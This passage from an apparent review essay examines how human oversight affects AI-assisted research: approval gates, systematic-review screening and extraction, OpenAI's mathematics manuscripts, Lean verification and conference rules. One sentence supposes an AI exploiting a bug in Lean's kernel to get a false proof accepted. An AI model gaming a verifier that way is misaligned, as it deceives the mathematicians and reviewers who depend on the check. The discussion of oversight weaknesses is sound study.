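The right-hand column avoids the counting problem, since no person could refuse a study in either of those groups. Fixed code alone cut failures from 14 of 20 runs to 7 of 20. This may be the most informative comparison in the paper, and it involves no human oversight. With so few runs, however, the difference just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056, Fisher's exact test).

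The evidence for the gates is weaker. With fixed code, failures fell from 7 runs in 20 to 4 when gates were added. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.48), and the three fewer failures could all be studies that the person stopped. With AI-written code, failures fell from 14 to 9, which could also be chance (p = 0.20). Fixed code and gates together did clearly better than neither (p = 0.004).

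Zhu and Wang also see signs that the safeguards reinforce each other. Removing them one at a time added 15 and 25 percentage points to the failure rate, while removing both added 50. That is 10 points more than the sum of the separate effects, but 10 points is only two runs in 20, and they rightly call this part exploratory.

The ungated version also lacked "gate-specific approval agents", whose job the paper doesn't explain. If these were AI agents that helped the person decide, some of the benefit of the human gates came from additional AI.

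The gates are still useful, because fixed code could not have chosen a worthwhile question or refused the inflammation study. But the paper's title credits human oversight with making AI-assisted social science reliable, and according to the ablation, code that the AI was not allowed to write deserves at least as much of the credit.

### How much effort should go to a gate?

Checking takes time, so Zhu and Wang also built a mathematical model of how a researcher should divide it. For each stage of a study, the researcher can spend effort on that stage's own gate or on general oversight of the whole workflow. The model gives the best share to spend at the gate as

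λ* = (1/ψA) log(χ n ψA / ψZ),

where log is the natural logarithm and

- λ* is the share of oversight effort to spend at the gate, from 0 to 1;
- n is the number of candidate outputs that the AI generates for the stage, such as eight possible research questions;
- χ describes how much the candidates vary in quality, with a high value when they are all about equally good and a low value when a few are far better than the rest;
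- ψA is how productive effort is at the gate;
- ψZ is how productive effort is in general oversight.

The formula comes from a trade-off between general oversight and effort at the gate. General oversight improves the final quality by a factor that grows with ψZ(1 − λ), where λ is the share of effort that goes to the gate. Comparing the candidates and fitting the chosen one into the study is a burden that lowers quality. This burden equals χ n e^(−ψA λ), so it shrinks as more effort goes to the gate. At the best split, the gain from a little more effort at the gate equals the loss from a little less general oversight, so χ n ψA e^(−ψA λ) = ψZ. Solving for λ gives the formula.

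Suppose χ = 2, ψA = 3 and ψZ = 2. With one candidate, the expression inside the logarithm is 2 × 1 × 3 / 2 = 3. Its logarithm is about 1.10, and dividing by 3 gives 0.37, so the researcher should spend 37% of her effort at the gate. With five candidates, the expression is 15 and the share rises to 90%. With seven, the formula gives slightly more than 1, so she should spend all her effort there.

In the model, it is best to have no gate when χ n ψA is no larger than ψZ. In the example with one candidate, this happens once ψA falls to 1. A person who approves everything without reading it has a gate productivity close to zero, so it would be better to drop that gate and spend the effort elsewhere. This result is sensible and fits the evidence on automation bias. The case for a gate therefore depends on its productivity, which institutions rarely measure.

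The formula has no term for how familiar the AI is with the data, so the recommended share is the same for the Liaoning registers as for UK Biobank if the other values are equal. Familiarity enters another part of the model, which predicts that the safeguards will prevent more failures on unfamiliar data. Zhu and Wang compared this prediction with their four datasets.

The experiment doesn't test the formula, because it switched all three gates on or off together and nobody measured χ, ψA, ψZ or how long the person spent at each gate. A researcher can use the model's general idea that more candidates need more checking, but has no basis yet for choosing 37% over 10%.

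### Improving a study or stopping it

A later experiment by the same team is a better test of whether gates improve the work, because the evaluators graded every paper, so nobody could raise the score by rejecting one. In *pAI-Econ-claude*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave an AI five tasks in economic theory, such as modelling how food labels affect shoppers. The AI did each task once in response to an ordinary request and once in a workflow with nine AI-run checks and six scheduled human decisions. The evaluators, a human economist and an AI model, compared the papers without knowing which method had produced each one.

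Both preferred the gated paper in four of the five tasks. Its flaws averaged 1.16 in severity on a scale from 0 to 3, against 1.58 for the ordinary version. It scored 3.10 out of 5 for overall usefulness, against 2.60.

The biggest gain came from a task with a planted error. The request for the food-label model described the American candy market as a monopoly, which it isn't. The ordinary version built its model on that premise. In the gated version, an AI check rejected the premise, the researcher confirmed the correction, and the AI modelled two competing firms instead. Without this task, the average gain in usefulness halves, from 0.50 to 0.25 points.

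In the human capital task, the gates made the paper worse. The task was to model why Chinese children of similar ability get different amounts of schooling depending on whether they are born in the city or the countryside. The ordinary version covered school quality, credit, barriers to migration and access to urban jobs. The gated version reduced these to a neater model whose main claims contained errors, even though its checks had flagged several related risks. The authors at first preferred the gated paper because it was more polished.

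A scheduled approval may involve very little. In a task on drug prices, the researcher approved the work at the early checkpoints without any substantive correction. The important change came later, when an AI check rejected a step in a proof and an AI search found a counterexample to one of the main claims. The researcher then accepted a narrower version of the claim. Human approval helped by putting the correction into effect, but the AI had found the error.

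The study had only five tasks and two evaluators, and the human evaluator knew the authors. The gated runs also used 4.6 to 18 times as much of the AI subscription's usage allowance as the ordinary runs and got more of an expert's attention. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the gates from that of the extra help. To do so, they would need to give the same expert equal time with the ordinary drafts, because an economist editing the candy paper might well have noticed that the market is not a monopoly.

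## Literature reviews with an AI assistant

Readers can check an economics paper by reanalysing its data, but they can't check a review of conflicting research this way, because its quality depends on judgements about which studies to trust. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026) tried an AI assistant on such a review. Over five weeks in late 2025, 13 climate scientists used it to assess the stability of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of ocean currents that carries heat across the Atlantic. They drew on 79 papers, went through 104 versions and spent a combined 46 hours and 33 minutes in the software.

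### How the climate assessment came together

The assistant, which ran on Google's Gemini, wrote an outline that the scientists reworked over 16 versions. It then expanded the outline into a full draft and searched for sources in a collection of about 1,660 papers the team had already assembled. The scientists divided the sections among themselves, more than doubled their total length and raised the number of references from 26 to 79. After the assistant merged the sections, four scientists made a final edit that cut the references to 67.

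Scientists could edit the text directly, or highlight a passage and tell the assistant what was wrong with it. The assistant then proposed a revision, which the scientist could accept, reject or change. For example, one scientist found the draft too vague and asked the assistant to explain how a shift in the tropical rain belt would threaten food security. About 80% of all revisions came from the assistant in this way.

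Buck and colleagues report that people contributed 58.3% of the final report. This is the share of its sentences (168 of 288) that had no counterpart in the assistant's first full draft. Gemini matched sentences that expressed the same idea, and one of the authors checked every match. Of the draft's 131 sentences, 123 (93.9%) had a counterpart in the final report.

Neither percentage measures how much of the text the scientists or the assistant wrote. New sentences count as human even if the assistant wrote them at a scientist's request, which probably happened often. A draft sentence counts as retained if its theme survives, even if the scientists changed its meaning. In one match that the paper gives as an example, the draft stated that scientists had reached a consensus that the AMOC is weakening, while the final report says that it "may have weakened". A false claim that the scientists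 removed therefore counts towards the AI content they kept. The 58.3% is better read as a measure of how much the report grew beyond its first draft.

### Errors the scientists corrected, and who judged the result

The two most important corrections concerned the false consensus and the level of confidence. In the draft, confidence that the AMOC had weakened since pre-industrial times was "medium". In the final report, confidence in attributing a long-term decline solely to human influence is "low". Buck and colleagues call this a downgrade, although the two sentences make different claims.

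The scientists also added evidence missing from the draft, including measurements suggesting that the circulation has been more stable than previously thought. When they asked for a range of estimates from several studies, the assistant sometimes gave one number from one study. When they pressed it to consider a dissenting paper, it could give that paper far too much space. Checking only that the cited papers existed would not have caught any of these problems.

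The 13 participants, who are also among the paper's authors, judged the quality of the report, and no outside expert graded it. Eight called it a solid foundation that needed minor polish, three were neutral and two thought it needed a significant overhaul. Nobody chose the option "peer-review ready".

The study also had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the same scientists would have written a better or worse report without the assistant, and the time saved is a guess. Most participants who gave an estimate said the work would have taken 100 to 200 hours without AI, which implies a speed-up of two to four times. But four of the 13 said the assistant had made them more than ten times faster. If that were true for everyone, the whole report would have taken over 460 hours without AI. The log also leaves out offline reading and the time spent assembling the collection of papers.

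Four participants felt that the AI's first draft had anchored their thinking, and three disagreed. Buck and colleagues argue that the draft did not limit the assessment, because the scientists added so much to it. Those additions don't show what a group working without a draft would have covered, and the draft may have influenced the participants without their noticing.

Comparing the final report with what the AI produced alone would take little work, because the paper includes the assistant's draft. Outside oceanographers could grade both without knowing which was which. The corrections suggest that the final report would score much higher. Measuring what the assistant added to the scientists' own abilities would require recruiting a second group of experts to do the work without it.

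### Screening when one of the two reviewers is an AI

Systematic reviews are easier to test because they follow a fixed method. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) describes the usual steps. A team writes a protocol, searches databases, screens every record against set criteria, extracts data from the studies that qualify, assesses their quality and combines their results. A review often takes more than a year, and most clinical guidelines depend on these reviews.

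Screening means deciding which records are relevant, first from titles and abstracts and then from full papers. In careful reviews, two people do this independently, because one person misses things. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), in a position statement on AI use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane and three partner organisations, put the risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study at about 13% when one person screens abstracts alone. They suggest that an AI could reduce this risk by acting as a second reviewer where a team has only one.

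The benefit of having both a person and an AI screen studies depends on how the team combines their decisions. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* distinguishes between working "in parallel", where a record goes forward if either the person or the AI includes it, and "in series", where both must include it. If the person misses 13% of relevant studies, the AI misses 10%, and their mistakes are unrelated, the team would miss about 1.3% in parallel and 21.7% in series.

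| Arrangement | Relevant studies missed |
|---|---|
| One person | 13% |
| Two people, either can include | 1.7% |
| A person and an AI, either can include | 1.3% |
| The AI screens first, and a person reads only what it kept | 21.7% |

The last arrangement saves the most work because the person never sees most of the records. It is also worse than one person working alone, because either the AI or the person can permanently exclude a relevant study. In practice, people and AI will often miss the same badly written abstracts, so the gain from working in parallel will be smaller than in the table.

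A 10% miss rate is realistic for the models tested recently, though most of those models are now old. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 found 90% to 100% of the eligible studies in five reviews and cut the screening work by 62% to 97%. Qwen 2.5 found only 77% to 89%. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* (2026), two locally run models found 67.5% and 80%, so people kept control of the exclusions.

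Instructions that make a model more cautious reduce the time it saves. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (2026) compares 515 prompts on four reviews. The most sensitive prompts found 98.8% of the relevant papers but would save only about one week of a 67-week review. The prompts that best balanced finding relevant papers with rejecting irrelevant ones would save more than eight weeks but found only 72.2% of the relevant papers.

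The number of papers an AI screener misses also depends on whether its choices are compared with the abstracts people passed or with the papers they finally included. In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* (2025), GPT-4o would have cut screening by about two-thirds without losing any paper included in the original review, but it excluded 25 papers that people had wanted to read in full. In one later update, it kept only 58% of the records that people had passed at the abstract stage, but again lost none that they finally included. People pass doubtful abstracts on purpose, so a disagreement at that stage is not always an error.

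Teams can test a model on their own topic before relying on it, but they need to choose the right measure. The protocol *Causes of mortality in humanitarian crises requiring coordinated response* (2026) lets an AI do the initial screening once it agrees with two human reviewers on at least 98% of abstracts in a batch of 300. If only six of those 300 were relevant, an AI that rejected everything would pass. It would be safer to require that the AI find a minimum share of the relevant studies, in a batch that contains enough of them to measure this.

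### Data extraction with a human checker

Data extraction means copying facts from each study, such as the number of patients, the dose and the size of the effect, into a standard table. Gartlehner (2024) explains in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* that either two people do this independently or one extracts and another checks. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite research suggesting that about 15% of the items people extract contain errors, most of them minor.

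The best test of an AI with a human checker took place inside six real reviews. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared the traditional human-only process with one in which versions of Claude from 2023 and 2024 extracted the data and a person checked it. The comparison covered 9,341 items from 63 studies, and the people who judged the discrepancies did not know which method had produced which answer.

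| | Claude and a human checker | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Sensitivity (share of the available data found) | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Incorrect items | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The difference in major errors could be due to chance, so the safest conclusion is that the assisted method was at least as accurate as people working alone. Human–AI work did better here than in the AI replication games, perhaps because the checker could compare each entry with a specific passage in a paper.

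Gartlehner and colleagues did not report how Claude performed without a checker, so we don't know how many of its errors the checkers caught. Missed items were the most common mistake under both methods. They are also the hardest for a checker to notice, because the table contains no wrong number that could prompt her to look at the paper.

Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025) tested AI output directly in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*. On 30 articles, the research tool Elicit found 92% of the data that two people had extracted, and ChatGPT found 89%. But the human extraction was the standard, so any correct answer that the people had missed counted as an AI error. Bianchi and Vogt (2025) concluded that a person may need to complete Elicit's extraction of "intervention effect", the number that matters most when a review combines its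 studies.

### How one mistake changes a pooled result

Meta-analysis statistically combines the results of several studies. In the simplest version, each study's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, a measure of how uncertain its estimate is, so more precise studies count for more.

Suppose four invented trials test a painkiller against a placebo on a 100-point pain scale. Three small trials find that it reduces pain by 8, 6 and 10 points, each with a standard error of 4. A large trial finds a reduction of only 1 point, with a standard error of 2. The small trials each get a weight of 1/16 and the large one gets 1/4, which is four times as much. The pooled reduction is therefore

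(8 + 6 + 10 + 4 × 1) / 7 = 4 points.

| What the review did | Pooled reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Found and read all four trials correctly | 4.0 | 1.0 to 7.0 |
| Missed the large trial | 8.0 | 3.5 to 12.5 |
| Missed the small trial that found 6 points | 3.7 | 0.5 to 6.9 |
| Recorded the 8-point reduction as an 8-point increase | 1.7 | −1.2 to 4.7 |

Missing the large trial doubles the apparent benefit, while missing one of the small trials barely changes it, even though the screener found three of the four trials in both cases, a sensitivity of 75%. Reversing a sign is an easy mistake because some papers report a fall in pain as a negative number and others as a positive one. Here, the reversed sign turns a clear benefit into a result that could be zero.

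Many reviews use a different model that weights studies more equally, which would reduce the influence of the large trial. With either model, a team can recalculate the result leaving out one study at a time, then have a second person extract the data from the most influential studies from scratch. This would focus human effort on the numbers that most affect the result, though it can't reveal a study that the screening missed.

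### Assessing quality, and keeping the second reviewer independent

Reviewers also assess the risk of bias in each study, for example by asking whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. The psychologist Brooke Macnamara summarises tests of AI on this task in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* (2026). On randomised trials, ChatGPT's accuracy ranged from 56.7% to 96.7% depending on the question, and Claude's from 80% to 98.3%. In 57% of the errors, the model identified the right grounds but reached the wrong verdict. A checker who only confirms that the passage the model quotes is in the paper would miss these errors.

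Macnamara was responding to a 2025 study by Jansen and colleagues, in which eight language models took less than an hour in total to extract data that would have taken a person an estimated 6,500 hours. Accuracy varied greatly between types of data, but Jansen and colleagues found no sign that it depended on a study's sociocultural context. They concluded that bias from the models' training was unlikely to be a problem for this task. Macnamara is concerned about bias in the people who use the output.

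If an AI highlights a passage, the reviewer may give it more weight than the rest of the paper. If the AI has read only the main PDF, the reviewer may forget to check the supplementary files. Macnamara expects people to defer more to an AI in the role of second coder or judge than to one described as an assistant. She also cites research in which people who felt more responsible for an outcome relied more on an algorithm, which weakens institutions' case for treating a named, responsible author as a safeguard.

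She also questions two of Jansen and colleagues' suggestions for efficient work. One is to keep adjusting the prompt until the AI extracts the data accurately. A first coder who does this may be training the AI to agree with her, in which case its agreement no longer confirms her work. The other is to call in a second person only when the first coder and the AI disagree. That person would see few of the papers and might not know the literature well enough to notice oddities.

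These are reasonable hypotheses, but Macnamara offers no new data. In the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, checkers who saw Claude's answers first did not let through more major errors than the human-only process did, which is some evidence against the most worrying version. Macnamara proposes a more direct experiment that would randomly assign skilled researchers to work without AI or to use it as an assistant, a second coder or a judge.

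A team can keep its judgments independent of the AI's by doing the human work first. In a review of *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer* (2026), two people extracted all the data before consulting Claude's version as a cross-check. This may catch more errors but saves no extraction time, so it suits the effect sizes better than the whole table.

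### RAISE and Cochrane's position

Cochrane is an international network that produces systematic reviews of health research. In November 2025 it issued a joint position with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which do similar work in other fields or by other methods. Flemyng and colleagues set out the terms:

- Authors remain responsible for the review, including the decision to use AI.
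- They may use AI if they can demonstrate that it won't compromise the review's rigour or integrity.
- They must report any AI that makes or suggests judgements, with its version, purpose, justification and limitations.
- They must use AI with human oversight.

The requirement to show that a tool is sound goes further than most general rules from universities and funders. The four organisations also support RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of recommendations that first appeared in 2024. It now has three parts, which Cochrane says cover the responsibilities of different groups, how to build and evaluate tools, and how to choose and use them.

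In *Right tool, right job*, part of Cochrane's 2026 guidance, Ella Flemyng explains how RAISE sorts uses of AI into five levels: acceptable with a brief justification, needing human verification, needing validation within the review, exploratory only, and unacceptable. For now, every tool based on a large language model falls under "proceed with mitigations", which means the team must either have people verify the output or test the tool within its own review. Cochrane was still teaching the RAISE framework in October 2026, at the webinar *A framework for selecting and using AI tools*.

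Flemyng says that a team that meets the first three expectations also meets the fourth, because oversight is the conscious and justified decision to use AI. By this definition, a team could validate a tool, leave its individual answers unchecked, and still satisfy the oversight requirement. A tool with a measured error rate can still be safer than a human checker whose catch rate is unknown, depending on whether the validation used enough similar studies.

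Cochrane is also running a large test called CESAR, which will try AI tools on about 15 updates of its reviews. The design is borrowed from clinical trials that add or drop treatments as results come in. Knowledgespeak, a publishing news service, reports that Cochrane chose the first two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions. According to slides presented at the National Academies, the aim is to compare people working alone with both partly and fully automated methods. This would include a comparison with AI alone, which the extraction trial lacks.

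CESAR also sets limits in advance for dropping a tool. It will drop a screening tool that finds fewer than 80% of relevant studies, or an extraction tool that finds less than 92% of the data or makes major errors in more than 3% of items. It will also drop a tool if even an optimistic reading of its results falls short of stricter targets, such as 95% for screening and 97% for extraction.

These limits are demanding. In the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, Claude and its checkers found 89.4% of the data, which would be too low for CESAR, while reviewers working without AI found 86.5%. CESAR may measure sensitivity against a different standard, so the figures may not be comparable. But if its human reviewers also score below 92%, Cochrane could drop a tool that does better than the people it would replace.

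## Mathematics papers produced faster than people can check them

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts that an unreleased AI model had written. The manuscripts covered 372 problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mathematicians could not decide in advance how many to check by hand, as teams that review medical evidence can do with studies. A computer can check many of the proofs step by step, more reliably than any human reviewer, but somebody still has to confirm that it checked the right theorem and explain the result to everyone else.

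### OpenAI's release of 6 October

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it published solutions or progress on roughly 9% of them. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

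It helps to know how many problems the model attempted. After OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in the summer, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison noted that the company had not said how many attempts had failed (Willison, 2026). Even so, the figure of 4,000 doesn't separate problems the model gave up on from problems where it wrote a wrong proof. Someone deciding how far to trust its next proof would want to know how many wrong proofs it wrote.

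On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. By 9 October the company had revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report. The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but that figure includes only the fatal errors that someone had found within a day, so it isn't the collection's error rate.

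During a dispute in August over OpenAI's earlier results, a spokesperson told reporters that the company took responsibility for their correctness and was meeting the usual standards for human mathematicians (Scientific American, *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026). In the notes to its October release, OpenAI warns that the papers are at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The computer scientist Lance Fortnow quotes this warning in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), his guide to 188 of the papers. Human mathematicians also post preprints with mistakes, but few would post hundreds of proofs they had not finished checking.

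According to 金融界, OpenAI's defence is that research manuscripts always improve through scrutiny, and that it corrects errors promptly and withdraws what it can't fix. Preprints normally work this way, but the volume matters here because much of the checking falls on people who did not choose to do it. The day after the release, a voluntary association of mathematicians that wants to protect the subject from AI complained that mathematicians had not asked for the work, and urged them to stop cooperating with OpenAI. In a September declaration quoted in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026), more than two dozen Fields medallists had already called AI companies' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark "detrimental to the science of mathematics".

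But holding everything back until experts had read it would have delayed other researchers, who can build on such results as soon as they are public. Fortnow's list includes papers on faster matrix multiplication and on the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release. It has promised better citations and exposition next time, and money for workshops on understanding the results.

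### What Lean guarantees

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Hales defines a formal proof as one that has been "exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of math" (*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026). Producing one used to take a lot of work. The formal version of Hales's own proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years.

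To use Lean, someone writes the theorem's statement and then its proof as code. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small core program, the kernel, tests each step against fixed rules of logic. The proof may use any result in Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems that Lean has already checked. If one step doesn't follow from the steps before it, Lean rejects the proof. A sign error that breaks an argument would therefore normally stop the code from compiling.

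None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean prevents such errors, because all three papers failed from the same mistake, and more than half the collection had no Lean code. A single mistake placed at random would probably have landed in a paper without it.

The better reason to trust Lean is that it applies the same rules to every line of a proof, whether a person or an AI wrote it. A human reviewer's catch rate, by contrast, can fall as errors become rarer, as in the invented example of the improving assistant. AI systems can now write formal proofs much faster than people. Hales reports that Anthropic's system produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

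Mathematicians can use the same tools to check their own work. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes using Lean to verify and improve his research papers, and links to instructions for anyone who subscribes to a leading AI model. Here the AI and Lean check the human author's work, the reverse of the usual oversight.

Lean itself can have bugs. This year its developers published an account of one in the kernel that could have let a false proof through, and there may be others. An AI trying to get its proof accepted by any means might find one before a person does. So far, such bugs are a much smaller worry than the parts of checking that Lean was never designed to do.

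### What a person still has to confirm

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, sets out the questions a reader should ask about AI-written Lean code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The first is whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is not equal to *cⁿ*. But in Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, even though Lean accepts it as well-formed.

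This slip is harmless because the statement is false, so Lean would reject every attempted proof. A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, a theorem may be meant to cover every network of a certain kind, but an error in the formal definition means that no network qualifies. The statement is then trivially true because it applies to nothing. Lean will accept a short, valid proof of it, and the paper's claim that a computer has checked the code will be true.

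The code may also prove less than the paper does. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's collection that have Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 (13%) whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One is a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that has been open since 1960. The main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive but is not the full conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every paper's main result, but a reader who saw a "Lean" label beside the title could easily assume it did.

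Checking a formal statement against a paper takes a Lean expert a few minutes when Mathlib already has the definitions, but can take far longer otherwise. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of journal pages. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines of AI-written code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

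Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that its system managed to prove it. A wrong definition usually makes a deep theorem false, and then no proof exists. But a proof doesn't rule out a wrong definition that makes the theorem easier, so a person should still read the 5,600 lines. Reading them takes a long time, but much less than reading the proof.

The code may also fail to compile on somebody else's computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most mathematicians could not have repeated the check without similar help, and oversight is weak when only the author can run the check.

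Buzzard complains that nobody has yet run these tests for many of the papers, though he has no particular reason to think that OpenAI's code will fail them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that rushing it could do lasting damage.

Lean also can't check whether a theorem is new or worth knowing, or whether anyone will learn from its proof. According to comments that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on a social network for mathematicians, most of OpenAI's papers were hard to read, even for experts, and people will eventually understand the proofs and produce enlightening versions, but this will take time. It may take less time than that suggests, since Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version of the Unique Games paper and got one. This led the commenter to ask why OpenAI hadn't done the same.

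### An AI's algorithm that people verified and simplified

On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper on the minimum spanning tree problem, which asks for the cheapest way to connect every point in a network. For example, an electricity company might want to link a group of villages with as little cable as possible. The paper gives a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Whether such a method existed had been an open question for decades.

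In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes the paper's statement on AI. According to the statement, the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The authors' role was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

Much as in OpenAI's release, the model supplied the ideas, but this time readers got one paper that three specialists had worked through and could answer questions about. Even if the model's original argument was already correct, the specialists saved every later reader the work of finding that out. The result was also a clear gain over people working alone, who had tried for decades without success.

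Other papers from the same month describe a similar division of labour. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), on a related problem about congestion in networks, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 found a first algorithm and a proof that the problem is hard to approximate. The human authors then simplified both results, replaced one of the algorithm's components, connected the hardness proof to earlier work and wrote the manuscript. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) reports that its authors developed their ideas in discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra and checked the correctness and originality of everything, including the references.

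The first statement is more useful to readers, because nobody can replace a component of an algorithm without understanding what it does. If the authors state only that they verified everything, readers can't tell whether the checking took an afternoon or a month.

### The STOC 2027 rules

STOC is one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, and its 2027 programme committee decided not to rely on such statements. The committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. It therefore adopted experimental rules:

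- Nobody may submit more than five papers.
- Submissions are public and carry their authors' names.
- Each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work.
- Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

The committee accepts that an AI may have found the proof, and it asks for evidence that at least one person understands it. The European Research Council, by contrast, tries to keep its reviewers from using AI.

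Suppose OpenAI had wanted to submit the 73 papers that Fortnow lists under theoretical computer science. Because the rules set a limit of five papers per person, it would have needed at least 15 people, and for each paper, one of them would have had to explain it on camera. Fifteen experts could probably do this, but it would take them time. The company would therefore have had to find human readers for its proofs before asking reviewers to look at them.

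The limit has not kept the total down. In November the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for the two previous editions. Some of the additional submissions may be good papers that people could not have written without AI, so the increase alone doesn't show that quality has fallen. But the number of qualified reviewers has surely not grown as fast. If each video lasted 20 minutes, watching them all once would take 555 hours.

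The rules are open to several reasonable objections. An author can rehearse a script that an AI wrote, and a recorded video allows no follow-up questions. A live conversation would test understanding better, but it would take far more of the reviewers' time. Public names may lead reviewers to favour famous authors. Publishing unreviewed work lets a rival ask an AI to improve on it before the conference decides. The limit of five may force a professor with many students to choose among them, though it hardly affects a student with one paper.

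The most important objection is that understanding a proof is different from checking it. Someone can clearly and sincerely explain an argument that contains a sign error. A video is good evidence that the author could recognize and fix a problem once somebody points it out, which matters after publication. Lean code with a carefully checked statement would be stronger evidence that the proof is correct, but it shows nothing about the author's understanding, so a conference could ask for both.

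### When the human answer key is wrong

In October 2026, a test in theoretical physics gave a reason to doubt that the person is the more reliable party, as all of this assumes. For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations, each with a definite answer. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers had at first counted as wrong because they differed from the human solutions, but the researchers checked again and found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

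An invented example shows why this will happen more often as models improve. If an answer key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 problems and an AI is wrong on 20 different ones, the two disagree 70 times, and the AI is right in 50 of those cases (71%). A reviewer who always sides with the key would catch all 20 of the AI's mistakes but also reject 50 correct answers. This under-reliance would look like rigorous oversight to anyone who trusted the key.

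Disagreement between a person and a strong model is therefore a reason to recheck both. Rechecking only the disagreements misses any problem on which both made the same mistake. The physics result applies to calculations with one right answer, and a model that calculates better than an expert may still be worse at deciding which calculation is worth doing.

### Output outruns shared evaluation

Mathematics is unusually well suited to oversight because Lean can do much of the checking. Most fields have nothing like it. Sergey Gusev and David Bernal Neira of Purdue University had swarms of coding agents work on optimisation theory and several areas of physical science. They supplied no scientific ideas and told the agents to make progress and not to stop. Within weeks the agents had produced more notes, drafts and proofs than the researchers could review, and they estimate that a full review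 would take months. They found no major scientific error in what they had checked, but the unchecked part could be worse.

Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that scientific publishing assumes authors have checked their own work before reviewers review it. When one person can produce more than they can read, that first check is missing. They also cite the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, in which 46% of those who said AI saved them time used over a quarter of that time to check its output.

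A group may have more time for checking than one person, but only if its members can see what there is to check. Sankaran and Banerjee (2026), in *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, observed three teams of four applied AI researchers. Each team had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper about tracking how research ideas develop, and could use Claude, Claude Code, ChatGPT and Copilot. A silent observer in each team logged the team's uses of AI and whether members accepted, changed or rejected the output.

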